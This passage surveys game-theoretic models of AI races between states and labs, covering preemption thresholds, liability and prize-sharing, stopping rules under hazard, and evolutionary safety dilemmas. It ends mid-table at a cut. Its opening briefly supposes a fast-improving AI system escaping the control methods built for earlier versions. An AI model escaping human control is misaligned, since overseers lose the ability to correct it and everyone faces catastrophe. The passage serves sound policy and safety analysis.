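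The second danger is loss of control, where a decisive prize increases both parts of *c*. A system that can overpower the world's militaries does more harm if it escapes, which raises the catastrophe loss *D*. It is also more likely to escape, because it would probably have to improve extremely fast to beat every rival, including those with advanced AI of their own. Control methods that worked on earlier versions might then fail before researchers could replace them. If progress were slower, rivals could keep up or intervene, and the prize would be less decisive.

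The third danger is that the winner loses its political system. A few people in control of such a machine would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as their country had over its rivals, which would make a coup much easier. This danger both adds to the harm and reduces the prize. If the United States is racing to protect liberal democracy, a victory that ends it is worth much less.

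Together these arguments give good reason to think that *c* is large whenever *g* is, but they don't establish that *c* is larger. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which it isn't. In their example, the United States thinks building superintelligence carries a 10% chance of losing control. It thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back, and it considers Chinese domination as bad as extinction. A government that cares only about survival will build. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* similarly warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if they could not accept falling behind.

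The risk of war can reverse that result. If building also carried an independent 15% chance of a ruinous war, the total risk would be 23.5%, and holding back would be safer. Whether the argument succeeds therefore depends on how likely a rival is to attack.

How much trust an agreement needs depends on the same numbers. Katzke and Futerman say that verification could be far from perfect, because mutual restraint is so much better than a race. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race, while a lone racer gets 2 and its rival gets 0. With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than an 11% chance that its rival will. In their US-China example, however, the United States would have to be more than 90% sure that China would not build, so poor inspections that might be enough in the first case might be useless there.

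### If both rise in step

If *g* and *c* grow at the same rate, the ratio between them stays fixed, and so does the type of game. Each country needs 64% confidence when *g* is 16 and *c* is 25, and it still needs 64% when they are 160 and 250. Neither country therefore gains by waiting for the game to change.

The amounts at risk still grow. With stakes of 16 and 25, a careful country whose rival races ends up 41 worse off than under mutual restraint. With stakes of 160 and 250, it ends up 410 worse off. Governments that dislike large losses more than the model assumes might ask for more confidence as the stakes rise, even though the threshold stays the same.

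Incentives that do not grow with the stakes also become less effective. If *g* is 16 and *c* is 10, a fine of 8 is enough to stop a country from racing. If both double, the temptation rises to 12 and the same fine is too small. The same happens with interim returns. In the repeated game with *p* at 0.9, an extra return of 1 per round for being careful sustains restraint at the original stakes but not at double the stakes. In this model, multiplying *g* and *c* by the same number has the same kind of effect as bringing AGI closer. Abraham and colleagues list a link between reward and cost as another assumption they have not yet explored.

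A larger prize would also make an agreement more valuable. *Against racing to AGI* points out that the fear of an adversary gaining a decisive lead is as much a reason to cooperate as to race. A binding agreement protects both sides from that outcome. But in a prisoner's dilemma, the temptation to cheat on an agreement grows along with its value.

If the catastrophe loss grows in proportion to the racing stakes, whether *c* exceeds *g* depends on the probabilities, not on the size of the prize. Suppose *D* is always five times the racing stakes, and a country that speeds up alone raises its chance of winning by 20 percentage points. Then *c* is larger than *g* if speeding up adds more than four percentage points to the chance of disaster, whether the prize is a billion dollars or control of the world.

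## Why a larger shared catastrophe may not deter a racer

In the RAND model, two countries can both hold back once the shared risk exceeds the gain from moving first. Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, argues that the size of the catastrophe makes no difference in a winner-takes-all race. Two rational states would deploy AGI at the same point whether a failure would give them one bad year or destroy them. The results differ because the models are based on different assumptions about what happens when one side waits.

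Tan, who works in finance, starts by asking why the United States and China are speeding up their pursuit of AGI when it is an extremely uncertain investment. Real options theory treats an investment as something like a financial option. The more uncertain the future, the more its owner gains by waiting to see how things turn out. The economist Helen Weeds showed in 2002 that even rivals in a patent race may all hold back for this reason.

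### The loss that cancels out

In Tan's model, either of two states can deploy AGI, and the game ends when one does. The leader pays an investment cost *I*. With probability *q* the system stays under control and is worth *V*, of which the follower gets a share *S*. Otherwise there is a disaster, and each state loses *D*.

Leader: (1 − *S*)*qV* − (1 − *q*)*D* − *I*

Follower: *SqV* − (1 − *q*)*D*

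The expected loss (1 − *q*)*D* appears in both lines because the follower has to live in the same world as the leader. A state that is choosing between leading and following subtracts one line from the other, and the loss disappears:

Leader − follower = (1 − 2*S*)*qV* − *I*

Leading is therefore better than following once *V* exceeds *I*/((1 − 2*S*)*q*), which does not depend on *D*. Tan calls this value the preemption threshold because a state deploys to forestall its rival once *V* passes it.

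A state with no rival would consider only whether deployment was worth the risk, so it would wait until the leader's payoff was above zero. This happens when *V* exceeds the survival threshold, (I + (1 − *q*)*D*)/((1 − *S*)*q*), which rises with *D*.

Suppose *I* is 10, *S* is 0 and *q* is 0.8. The preemption threshold is 12.5 for any *D*. The survival threshold is 37.5 when *D* is 100 and 112.5 when *D* is 400. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the suicide region, where fear of the rival drives a state to deploy at an expected loss. The region's width grows from 25 to 100 as *D* rises. The table shows a state's payoffs inside the region when *V* is 20.

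| | *D* = 100 | *D* = 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy first | −14 | −74 |
| Let the rival deploy first | −20 | −80 |
| Gain from going first | 6 | 6 |
| Neither deploys | 0 | 0 |

The gain from going first is 6 in both columns, even though both states would much rather that nobody deployed.

If the follower gets a share of the prize, the region exists only when (1 − *q*)*D* is greater than *IS*/(1 − 2*S*). With a share of 25% and the other numbers unchanged, *D* has to be above 25.

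Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A state that does not strike first is assumed to stay safe, so waiting is worth zero, and a strike is worthwhile only if the value of winning exceeds (I + (1 − *q*)*D*)/*q*, where *q* is now the chance of disarming the enemy. A more destructive war raises that threshold. In a January 2026 article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Tan wrote that mutually assured destruction is "merely a baseline condition" in the AGI race.

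The contrast with the nuclear case depends more on what is assumed to happen if a state waits than on the weapons. The nuclear formula is the survival threshold with *S* set to zero. A state that was certain enemy missiles were about to launch would also have to count the cost of nuclear war whether it attacked or waited.

Tan also concludes that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable AI accident, would do little to slow the race, because a higher estimate of *D* does not change the preemption threshold. But an accident could also change estimates of *q*, which affects the threshold. If both states came to believe a system had only a 50% chance of staying under control, the threshold would rise from 12.5 to 20. That would deter a state whose prize was worth 15, but not one whose prize was worth 1,000.

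### When a racer thinks it is the safer one

So far both states have the same chance of keeping control. If a state believes that its own system would be safer than its rival's, the loss no longer cancels. With *S* at zero, the gain from leading becomes

*q*_self *V* − *I* + *D*(*q*_self − *q*_rival)

Tan calls the last term the saviour premium. Suppose a state puts its own chance of keeping control at 80% and its rival's at 75%. When *D* is 100, the premium is 5 and the preemption threshold falls from 12.5 to 6.25. When *D* is 200, the premium is 10, which covers the whole investment. The state would then deploy a system worth nothing to it just to keep its rival from going first.

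A greater danger therefore makes this racer speed up, and a warning shot could make it hurry more. Tan sees the same reasoning among developers. Amodei has argued that Anthropic needs to be at the frontier to influence the industry's safety standards, and Elon Musk presented his company xAI as a corrective to less trustworthy rivals. Such beliefs are especially dangerous when two states each believe they are the safer one, because both can act on that belief even though at least one of them is wrong.

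The premium becomes a penalty for a state that thinks its rival is safer. If it puts its own chance of deploying safely at 75% and its rival's at 80%, its preemption threshold is 20 when *D* is 100 and 40 when *D* is 400. A larger catastrophe does deter this state, because it thinks deploying first would make the catastrophe more likely.

### Liability and a shared prize

One of the two remedies Tan proposes is to make the leader liable for a cost that the follower does not bear. If a failed deployment costs the leader an extra *K*, the preemption threshold becomes (I + (1 − *q*)*K*)/((1 − 2*S*)*q*). In the example with *D* at 100, a *K* of 100 raises the threshold from 12.5 to 37.5, which closes the suicide region.

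Tan's revised paper of May 2026 sets a stricter standard. A planner who cared about both states would count the disaster twice, once for each, and would wait until *V* reached 62.5. *K* has to be 200, which is twice *D*, for the leader to wait that long.

Tan concedes that nobody could put up twice the cost of global ruin and that no court could collect it after an extinction. A company also can't lose more than it owns. Tan therefore proposes that the developer hand over collateral in advance, perhaps through an escrow account, and forfeit it for deploying without a safety certificate, whether or not a disaster follows.

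This version needs less money than Tan's formula implies, because the formula multiplies *K* by the chance of failure, here 20%. If a developer always loses its deposit when it deploys without certification, a deposit of 40 has the same effect as a liability of 200. Between rival states, though, it is hard to see who would hold the deposit.

The other remedy is to share the prize. To bring the preemption threshold up to the planner's standard, the follower's share has to be

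*S* = (1 − *q*)*D*/(*I* + 2(1 − *q*)*D*)

That is 40% when *D* is 100 and 47% when *D* is 400. At 50%, neither state gains by going first, however large the prize. Tan suggests a windfall clause, a promise made in advance to distribute the extraordinary profits from AGI. The remedies can also be combined. If the follower gets 25%, the liability needed in the first case falls from 200 to 75.

Money is easier to share than military dominance. A state with a decisive strategic advantage could also break its promise to share, so prize-sharing is least credible in a winner-takes-all race, which is where Tan recommends it.

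In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) finds that a more drastic form of sharing slows the race in a model of competing companies. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and each would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. In practice, labs publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read whatever they release.

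### Why the RAND model gives a different answer

A catastrophe affects a state's decision only to the extent that the decision changes the probability of the catastrophe. If that probability is 20% whether or not the state deploys, the catastrophe should not count against deploying, however large *D* is.

In Tan's model, the follower's rival will deploy an equally dangerous system whatever the follower does, so the follower's restraint prevents nothing. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, two countries avoid all of the added risk if both hold back, but either can bring it back by racing. Once one country is racing, the other can't reduce the risk by holding back, as in Tan's model, so mutual racing remains an equilibrium at any level of danger.

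Tan's payoffs also allow for restraint. With *V* at 20 and *D* at 100, a state that deploys while its rival waits gets −14, but it would get 0 if it also waited. It gains by deploying only if it expects the rival to deploy. The suicide region is therefore a coordination game. Tan considers voluntary pauses unlikely to work because they leave the payoffs unchanged, but inside this region an agreement to wait would hold without penalties or other changes to the payoffs if each side trusted the other.

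A larger *D* even helps, because it widens the region where restraint holds without enforcement. When *V* is 60 and *D* is 100, deploying against a waiting rival yields 18, so restraint needs enforcement. When *D* is 400, deploying yields −42, so a racer does better to wait as long as its rival does.

A small extension of Tan's model covers the cases in between. Let *r* be the chance that the rival deploys if this state waits, and suppose each state gets zero if neither deploys. If *S* is zero, the state should deploy when *V* exceeds (I + (1 − *r*)(1 − *q*)*D*)/*q*.

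| Chance that the rival deploys anyway | Threshold at *D* = 100 | Threshold at *D* = 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 90% | 15 | 22.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 62.5 |
| 0% | 37.5 | 112.5 |

The top row is Tan's preemption threshold and the bottom row is the survival threshold. The size of the catastrophe affects the threshold in every row except the top one. With even a 10% chance that the rival would wait, the larger *D* raises the threshold by half.

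The RAND assumption fits the earlier part of a race better. Until either side has a system it could deploy, each can slow down and see whether the other does the same. Tan's discussion of monitoring supports this, since a state that can confirm its rival is years from deploying can ignore the threat of preemption and put safety first.

Tan's assumption fits the end of a race, when a rival has a finished system and has decided to use it. Monitoring may then make matters worse, since a state that sees it is about to lose might rush out an unsafe system. Some rivals would hold back even at that stage. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that can deploy a technology before they have learned to make it safe. In the model, if the states are only moderately hostile or the trailing state is not very capable, the trailing state does not use the risky technology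 unless it catches up.

When several actors race, one actor's restraint usually prevents only some of the danger. Gan models three labs during a takeoff period, which runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab's research creates about a third of the danger. In an illustrative scenario that assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at racing speed, the labs finish the takeoff period in 18 months. If all three followed the same rule on how much computing power goes into research, the period would stretch to 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 4%. If only one lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of that reduction in risk.

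### What both sides gain by waiting

Tan's thresholds compare leading both with following and with nothing. They leave out what the two states would gain by waiting together, even though safety improves with time in the model. The model sets *q* at 1 − e^(−*kt*), where *t* is the time spent on safety research and *k* is how fast that research works. If *q* reaches 80% after two years, it reaches 90% after about 2.9 years and 99% after about 5.7.

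The table shows what happens if the states wait and then race anyway, each with an even chance of going first. It still uses 20 for *V* and 100 for *D*, and leaves out any loss from delay.

| Years of safety research | *q* | Leader | Follower | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | −14 | −20 | −17 |
| 2.9 | 90% | −2 | −10 | −6 |
| 5.7 | 99% | 8.8 | −1 | 3.9 |

An extra eleven months cuts the average loss by almost two-thirds, even though the pause ends in a race. This affects the preemption threshold only through *q*, because a state that compares only leading with following ignores what both states could have had later.

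Preemption is one reason to doubt that the states could achieve this gain. Suppose *V* is growing and both states expect it to pass the survival threshold, where deploying becomes better than waiting even if the rival waits. Each would rather deploy just before *V* gets there, at a small loss, than be the follower and lose 20. The rival can anticipate this and plan to deploy slightly earlier, and the same reasoning repeats back to the date when *V* reaches the preemption threshold. A pause therefore needs some arrangement for the date when waiting stops being in each side's interest, such as penalties that start then or a shared prize.

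Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms includes a benefit from waiting together. In one example, set in the middle range of danger, a firm with a small lead considers slowing until its rival catches up. If the rival will keep racing regardless, slowing earns the leader 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 from racing at once, because the leader gives up its lead for only a short period of safety. If the rival will also slow down once they are level, the safety lasts and slowing is the better choice.

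In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends on the most advanced system, so the leader can reduce it alone until the rival catches up. When the danger is high enough, the leader gains by slowing for a while, even if the rival never slows. The states in Tan's model can't reduce the danger alone. Fudenberg and Koh add that firms could sustain restraint more easily if they also took account of the harm to the rest of society, whereas a larger shared loss makes no difference in Tan's symmetric race.

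Fudenberg and Koh (2026) present an earlier model in *Racing to Ruin*. They find that when the risk is high compared with the profit from further progress, a firm prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops. They quote two executives who describe much the same preference. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

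## When competing firms stop scaling up their systems

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh ask how far two firms will push a dangerous technology before both stop. Each firm's technology advances at the same steady speed until the firm stops, and stopping is final. A firm that has stopped keeps earning from what it has already built. Its profit rises with its own technology and falls as its rival's improves.

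While either firm is still advancing, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. This danger ends once both have stopped. The hazard rate depends only on the more advanced system and never falls as that system improves. It is as if disaster would strike at some unknown level of capability, which a firm could reach only by going beyond the most advanced system so far.

### When another step stops paying

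Suppose one firm has stopped and the other is deciding whether to continue. If the second firm also stops, it is worth its yearly profit divided by its discount rate, the rate at which it marks down future income. With a yearly profit of $100 million and a discount rate of 10%, it is worth $1 billion. If another year's advance would raise its profit by 12%, its value would rise by $120 million. At a hazard rate of 5%, the expected loss from that year is about $50 million, which is less than the gain, so the firm continues.

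It stops when the proportional gain in profit from advancing a little further has fallen to the hazard rate. With *y* for yearly profit and *x* for the firm's own technology, that is when

(1/*y*)(d*y*/d*x*) = λ

Under this condition, a firm keeps scaling up if the prize is growing quickly enough relative to the level of danger, whatever the size of the prize. If the firm were ten times as profitable, another year would bring $1.2 billion and put about $500 million at risk, and the decision would be the same. The loss grows with the prize because the prize is part of what the firm would lose. A race can therefore end without any rise in danger if profit growth keeps slowing.

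A larger market can even shorten the race. In the first version of their paper, Fudenberg and Koh consider two firms that sell the same product and use better technology to lower their costs. In a large market, the firms already earn wide margins, so a further cut in costs raises those margins by a smaller proportion. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, the firms advance for a little over half a unit of time when the highest price any buyer would pay is 5, and not at all once it reaches 9.

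All this assumes that the firm considers only the loss of its own business in a disaster. If it also cared about harm to others, and that harm was as large as the firm's own value, it would stop when the gain fell to twice the hazard rate. If the harm to others were a fixed amount, it would shrink relative to the firm's value as that value grew, so a larger prize would mean a longer race.

### How far rivalry carries the frontier

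When both firms are still running, each has to consider what the other will do next, and there may be several equilibria. Fudenberg and Koh show that in every equilibrium the more advanced firm stops between two points.

The later point is where a firm would stop if it always believed its rival was about to stop. Such a firm expects each step to put it ahead for good, but its rival keeps pace and takes back some of the gain. The earlier point is where a monopolist would stop, meaning a firm whose rival never advances. It comes earlier because the model assumes that a firm gains proportionally at least as much from advancing when its rival is close behind as when its rival is far behind. A small lead over an equal can win many customers that a firm far ahead would already have.

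In an invented example, two firms are level and already well under way. Today, advancing raises a firm's profit by 30% a year if its rival stands still, and this gain falls by five percentage points each year. The monopolist's gain from advancing starts at 20% and also falls by five points a year. The hazard rate starts at 2% and rises by two points a year.

| Year | Gain with rival level | Monopolist's gain | Hazard rate | Chance of disaster so far |
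|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 20% | 2% | 0% |
| 1 | 25% | 15% | 4% | 3% |
| 2 | 20% | 10% | 6% | 8% |
| 2.6 | 17% | 7% | 7% | 11% |
| 3 | 15% | 5% | 8% | 14% |
| 4 | 10% | 0% | 10% | 21% |

The monopolist stops scaling up after about 2.6 years, and competing firms stop by year 4 at the latest. Competition can therefore raise the chance of disaster from 11% to 21%.

The proof of the upper bound works backwards from year 4. If one firm has already stopped by then, the other stops too, because the gain from continuing no longer outweighs the hazard. If both are still running, either can end the race by stopping, since its rival will see this and follow. Continuing against an active rival is no better than continuing against one that has stopped, which is already worse than stopping. So neither firm goes past year 4. In Tan's race the shared loss cancels out because the rival will deploy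 anyway, but here one firm's stopping causes the other to stop.

The lower bound is year 2.6, because the last firm still running has at least as much to gain from another step as the monopolist and so won't stop before then. The race could end earlier only if both firms stopped at the same moment, but either would then do better to wait an instant, see its rival stop and carry on alone.

Between these points, the firms either stop together at year 4 or stop one after the other before then. A firm might stop first, even though it loses by falling behind, because its rival then has less to gain from pulling further ahead and so stops sooner. If the loss from falling behind is large enough, neither firm will stop first and both will continue until year 4. That loss can therefore lengthen the race, but it doesn't change the upper bound.

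The upper bound depends on the gain from advancing and on the hazard. If the gain were seven points higher throughout, the firms could keep scaling up until year 5. If the hazard rose by four points a year instead of two, they would stop by about year 3.1.

### When a stop takes time to notice

The upper bound relies on each firm seeing immediately that the other has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that the news arrives after a random delay. Until it does, the firm that stopped loses business to a rival that is still improving and remains exposed to the danger the rival creates.

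If the average delay is long enough, stopping first is never better than racing on. If its rival races until it hears news, each firm then does best by never stopping. Both firms can race forever, in which case a disaster is certain to come eventually. Other equilibria, in which both firms stop, still exist.

The delay has to be very long, however. In a simplified case, each year of a firm's own advance raises its profit at a steady rate α, each year of its rival's advance lowers it at a rate β, and the hazard rate stays at λ, which is higher than α. With a discount rate of δ, racing forever sustains itself only if the average delay is at least

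(λ − α + β)/(αδ)

With the paper's numbers, this delay is 15 years if one unit of time is a year. Those numbers include a hazard rate of 1 a year, at which disaster would come after a year on average. With a milder hazard of 12%, a gain of 10%, a loss of 5% to the rival's progress and a discount rate of 10%, the delay is 7 years. A company could hardly hide for that long that it had stopped developing new models, so rivals' slowness to find out is, on its own, a weak explanation for a permanent race.

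The problem is smaller when firms learn sooner that a rival has stopped. Each firm would rather stop second, once it knows the other has stopped, so both may scale past the upper bound while they wait. But a firm that outlasts its rival gains only the extra profit it earns during the delay, while every further month of racing leaves both firms worse off. If news travels fast enough, neither firm waits long, and the expected overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the average delay.

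### When a firm doubts that its rival will ever stop

Doubts about the rival are a bigger obstacle to stopping. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm is either rational or a "crazy type" that never stops, and that neither knows which kind it faces. They again use the simplified case, in which two rational firms would both stop today if each were sure the other was rational.

A firm could stop first and hope that a rational rival follows when it hears the news, or the two could stop on an agreed date. With an agreed date, each firm would be tempted to keep racing until it hears that the other has stopped. Waiting protects a firm against a rival that never stops. If the rival has stopped, the only downside of waiting is some extra danger during the delay.

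When trust is low, each firm does better by waiting for news that the other has stopped than by stopping in either way. Neither firm stops first, so the news never arrives, and disaster is certain even if both firms are rational.

At intermediate levels of trust, firms can keep to an agreed stopping date. Each firm may still think its rival is unlikely to stop, but the chance is high enough that the firm expects to lose more by waiting to stop than it gains in protection. Racing forever is also an equilibrium, because neither firm would stop first without an agreement.

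When trust is high, a firm that expects its rival to keep racing does better by stopping first, so racing forever is no longer an equilibrium. Two rational firms may still each wait for the other to stop. The chance that they both wait forever is at most (r/p)², where r is the odds of a rival being rational at which stopping first becomes worthwhile, and p is the odds the firms actually assign. The ratio is squared because the race continues only if both firms wait.

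Faster news makes stopping first more attractive, but it also makes waiting for confirmation cheaper. The second effect can come first. With the numbers in the paper, this is what happens to firms that give each other only an 8% chance of being rational:

| Average delay | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|
| More than 2.3 years | Rational firms stop on an agreed date, or both race forever |
| 0.6 to 2.3 years | Both race forever |
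| Less than 0.6 years | Racing forever is no longer an equilibrium |

Monitoring that shortens the delay in news can't make up for very low trust. An inspector who cut the delay from three years to one would remove the only safe outcome. Cutting it to six months would make a stop possible again, but two rational firms could still race forever with a probability of up to 90%. Even instant news would lower that limit only to about 30%.

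An 8% chance is enough to sustain any cooperation only because the hazard in the paper's example is so high. The next table applies the same formulas to milder invented hazards, again with a 10% discount rate and a rival's progress costing a firm 5% of its profit a year. The third column shows the delay beyond which even firms sure of each other's rationality could race forever. The last column shows the minimum probability a firm must assign to its rival being rational for racing forever to stop being an equilibrium, given an average delay of one year.

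| Gain from advancing | Hazard rate | Longest tolerable delay | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 7 years | 44% |
| 10% | 20% | 15 years | 22% |
| 11.5% | 12% | 4.8 years | 55% |

As the danger grows, competing firms can stop scaling up even if they trust each other less and take longer to learn what their rivals are doing. The opposite is true if the gain from advancing grows instead.

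### More firms, unequal firms and unknown hazards

The upper bound also holds with more than two firms. Each firm that stops knows that the others will see it stop and face the same choice, until only one is still running. If every active firm adds to the hazard, the bound depends on the hazard that one firm creates alone, because that is the only hazard left when the last firm decides whether to stop. In the invented example, if each of the two firms causes half the hazard, the latest stopping point moves from year 4 to about year 4.8.

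The problem is harder when firms differ. *Competitively Irresponsible* (2025) models several players who decide how tightly to restrict a risky technology before they compete with it. Tighter restrictions make a catastrophe less likely but also make the technology weaker. In any equilibrium in which no player randomises, all the players choose the same level of safety, and only the most reckless player's preferences determine which levels can be sustained. The model doesn't include stopping dates, but a similar problem could arise in Fudenberg and Koh's race. If one firm thought the hazard was half its true level, it might keep scaling up well past year 4, and the danger would continue even after its rival stopped.

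The firms in *Racing to Ruin* don't know when disaster will strike, but they agree on the odds. Real firms could easily disagree. Stafford and colleagues recall that in 1942 the physicist Edward Teller realised that a nuclear reaction might ignite the hydrogen in the oceans or the nitrogen in the atmosphere. His calculations were flawed, but physicists went on worrying until the first bomb test in 1945. Without agreement on the odds, a firm can't be sure its rival will follow if it stops, even if it is certain the rival is rational.

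The model also limits how bad a disaster can be for a firm. Profits fall to zero and no lower, so staying in business is always worth something. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reach a more pessimistic result. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, firms in their model may keep racing even when the expected value of achieving AGI is negative, because a catastrophe hurts every firm, whoever causes it. They also find that a company can slow its competitors by credibly committing to more safety and a slower pace.

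### Danger that outlasts the race

The assumption that danger ends when development stops may be the least realistic. It suits a disaster that happens during training, but a system that could help someone build a biological weapon remains dangerous for as long as people can use it. Fudenberg and Koh examine this case in an appendix. If the hazard stays at its highest level after both firms stop, the latest stopping point comes when the proportional gain has fallen to

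λ′/(δ + λ)

where λ′ is the rise in the hazard rate from another year's advance. A firm can no longer escape the existing danger by stopping. All it can do is prevent the danger from growing, so the growth of the hazard now matters more than its level.

In the invented example, with a discount rate of 10%, the latest stopping point happens to stay at year 4. But suppose the hazard rate is a constant 20%. If the danger ends with the race, the firms stop by year 2, when the gain has fallen to 20%. If the danger continues after the race, they may keep going until year 6, when there is nothing left to gain, so a large but steady danger would do nothing to stop them.

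Stopping may not be final either. Fudenberg and Koh defend the assumption that it is by arguing that rebuilding teams and infrastructure would be costly, but a developer that only pauses could keep both. Their later model, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, lets firms pause and resume, while existing systems remain dangerous until safety research catches up. In that model, they compare the hazard with the extra profit a firm earns by racing instead of keeping pace with safety.

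Suppose a year of full-speed development raises a firm's own profit by 20% and lowers its rival's by 10%, and safety research advances at half that speed. If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety, each gains an extra half-year of progress per year, worth a net 5%. Both firms therefore do better by racing if the hazard, averaged to allow for danger rising as the race goes on, is below 5%. A firm whose rival always races would lose half a year of its own progress, worth 10%, by slowing down, so racing remains an equilibrium up to a hazard of 10%. Between 5% and 10%, both racing and restraint are equilibria.

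If safety research moved at three-quarters of full speed, these limits would fall to 2.5% and 5%. Faster safety research reduces both the reward for racing and the danger of it, and Fudenberg and Koh show that the smaller reward has the larger effect on whether firms race.

Secrecy threatens restraint more when firms can restart scaling. In the middle range, restraint lasts only if the lag between building a model internally and releasing it is short enough. With safety research at half speed, a firm that secretly races for a year gains a half-year lead before its rival can respond, and can keep it even if the rival then races too. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, perhaps through an outside evaluator such as METR working inside the company. In their model, earlier disclosure never undermines restraint, because neither firm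 doubts that its rival is rational.

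## Short races and long races in evolutionary models

The firms in *Racing to Ruin* work out what their rivals will do and choose the best reply. Evolutionary game theory assumes much less foresight. It models a population whose members copy whichever strategies have been succeeding, to find which strategies become common. John Maynard Smith and George Price founded the field in 1973 with a mathematical treatment of contests between animals, as Han recounts in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022). A successful strategy spreads among animals because those using it leave more offspring, and among companies because others imitate it.

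Han, Pereira and colleagues applied this approach to the AI race in *To regulate or not* (2019). They found that the same level of danger can lead to caution in a long race and recklessness in a short one.

### A race among imitators

A hundred development teams race in pairs through *W* rounds of development for a prize *B*. In every round, the two teams also share a smaller benefit *b* from the products they already sell. A safe team pays a cost each round and advances one step. An unsafe team avoids this cost and advances *s* steps, so it finishes in *W*/*s* rounds and wins the whole prize against a safe rival. Teams that finish together split the prize.

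Only unsafe teams risk a setback, which wipes out everything a team has earned. A team that never takes precautions has a chance *p*ᵣ of suffering one over the whole race.

Some teams are always safe and some are always unsafe. Others are conditionally safe: they start safe and then copy whatever their rival did in the previous round. Sometimes a team compares itself with another and may adopt its strategy. In the main examples, a team has a 73% chance of copying one that earns 10 more per round. Teams also occasionally try a strategy at random. The population usually settles on a single strategy for a long time before another replaces it, and the model gives the share of time the population spends on each.

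When two strategies compete in a large population, the one that earns more when half the teams use each is more common in the long run. This is the same test as risk dominance.

### Two lines in a short race

In the main examples, *B* is 10,000, *b* is 4, safety costs 1 per round and *s* is 1.5. If the race lasts 100 rounds, the prize is worth 100 per round, so *b* and the cost of safety hardly matter and the table leaves them out. It shows a team's average earnings per round as a multiple of *B*/(2*W*), the amount each team earns when both are safe.

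| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe team | 1 | 0 |
| Unsafe team | 2*s*(1 − *p*ᵣ) | *s*(1 − *p*ᵣ) |

If every team is safe, each earns 1. If every team is unsafe, each earns *s*(1 − *p*ᵣ). Safety is therefore better for the teams as a group when

*p*ᵣ > 1 − 1/*s*

To find out whether safety spreads, suppose half the teams are safe. A safe team then earns the average of 1 and 0, and an unsafe team earns the average of the two entries in its row. Safety does better when 1 is greater than 3*s*(1 − *p*ᵣ), or

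*p*ᵣ > 1 − 1/(3*s*)

When *s* is 1.5, these lines are at 0.33 and 0.78. Below 0.33, in what Han and colleagues call the innovation zone, teams skip precautions and earn more by doing so. Above 0.78, in the compliance zone, safety spreads without regulation. The dilemma zone is between the lines, where teams would earn more if all were safe but unsafe behavior spreads anyway. At a *p*ᵣ of 0.6, two safe teams earn 50 each per round and two unsafe teams earn 30 each, but an unsafe team with a safe rival earns 60 and leaves the rival almost nothing.

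The dilemma zone contains two of the games from the RAND model, although Han and colleagues don't separate them. The teams are in a prisoner's dilemma up to a *p*ᵣ of 0.67, and in a coordination game from there to 0.78. At 0.7, a team does best by being safe only if it is at least 82% sure that its rival is safe.

Conditional safety helps little in a short race. The unsafe team is half a step ahead after one round, and it keeps that lead when its rival starts copying it, because both then move at the same speed. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) includes a fourth strategy, which opens unsafely and then copies its rival. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports this model's results for the races of about nine rounds that researchers have used to test people and language models. Always unsafe is the most common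 strategy at a *p*ᵣ of 0.1, the unsafe opener at 0.6 and conditional safety at 0.9.

Neither line depends on the size of the prize, because once the prize dominates the other payoffs, making it ten times larger multiplies both the reward for recklessness and the loss from a setback by ten. The lines do depend on how much faster a team moves by skipping precautions. If skipping them tripled a team's speed, the lines would be at 0.67 and 0.89.

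### Why a long race favours caution

If the race lasts a million rounds, the prize is worth only a hundredth of a unit per round, and nearly all of the teams' earnings come from what they sell along the way. Two safe teams earn 1 each per round and two unsafe teams earn 2 each, before allowing for setbacks. A conditionally safe team with an unsafe rival loses a little in the first round and then matches its rival for the rest of the race, so its late start now makes almost no difference to its earnings.

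With these numbers, conditional safety spreads once *p*ᵣ is above 0.25. But safety is better for the group only above 0.5, because two unsafe teams earn 2(1 − *p*ᵣ) each. Between 0.25 and 0.5, the teams become so cautious that they earn less, and Han and colleagues would encourage risk-taking in this range.

Monitoring can widen this gap. Suppose an unsafe team has a 50% chance in each round of being caught and losing that round's benefit. Unconditional safety then spreads even if *p*ᵣ is zero, though the teams would earn more by skipping precautions whenever *p*ᵣ was below 0.33. In a short race the same monitoring has almost no effect, because a team that is caught loses that round's benefit but keeps its place in the race.

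The case for encouraging risk has two weaknesses. The model measures social welfare by the teams' average payoff, so harm to customers and bystanders doesn't count. Also, only the winner can suffer a setback, so a conditionally safe team that loses the race escapes one even if it copied its unsafe rival for almost the whole race. When Han and colleagues let the setback destroy both teams' earnings, the threshold for conditional safety rises from 0.25 to 0.5, and the teams are no longer too cautious.

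### From a long race to a short one

Each race in the model has a fixed length, but *W* can also stand for the number of rounds left, which shrinks as AI approaches the goal. The prize per remaining round then grows, and the long race gradually becomes a short one. A tenfold increase in the prize has almost the same effect as a tenfold cut in the number of rounds. The table applies the model's formulas to the main example, without monitoring.

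| Rounds left | Safety is better for the teams above | Conditional safety spreads above |
|---|---|---|
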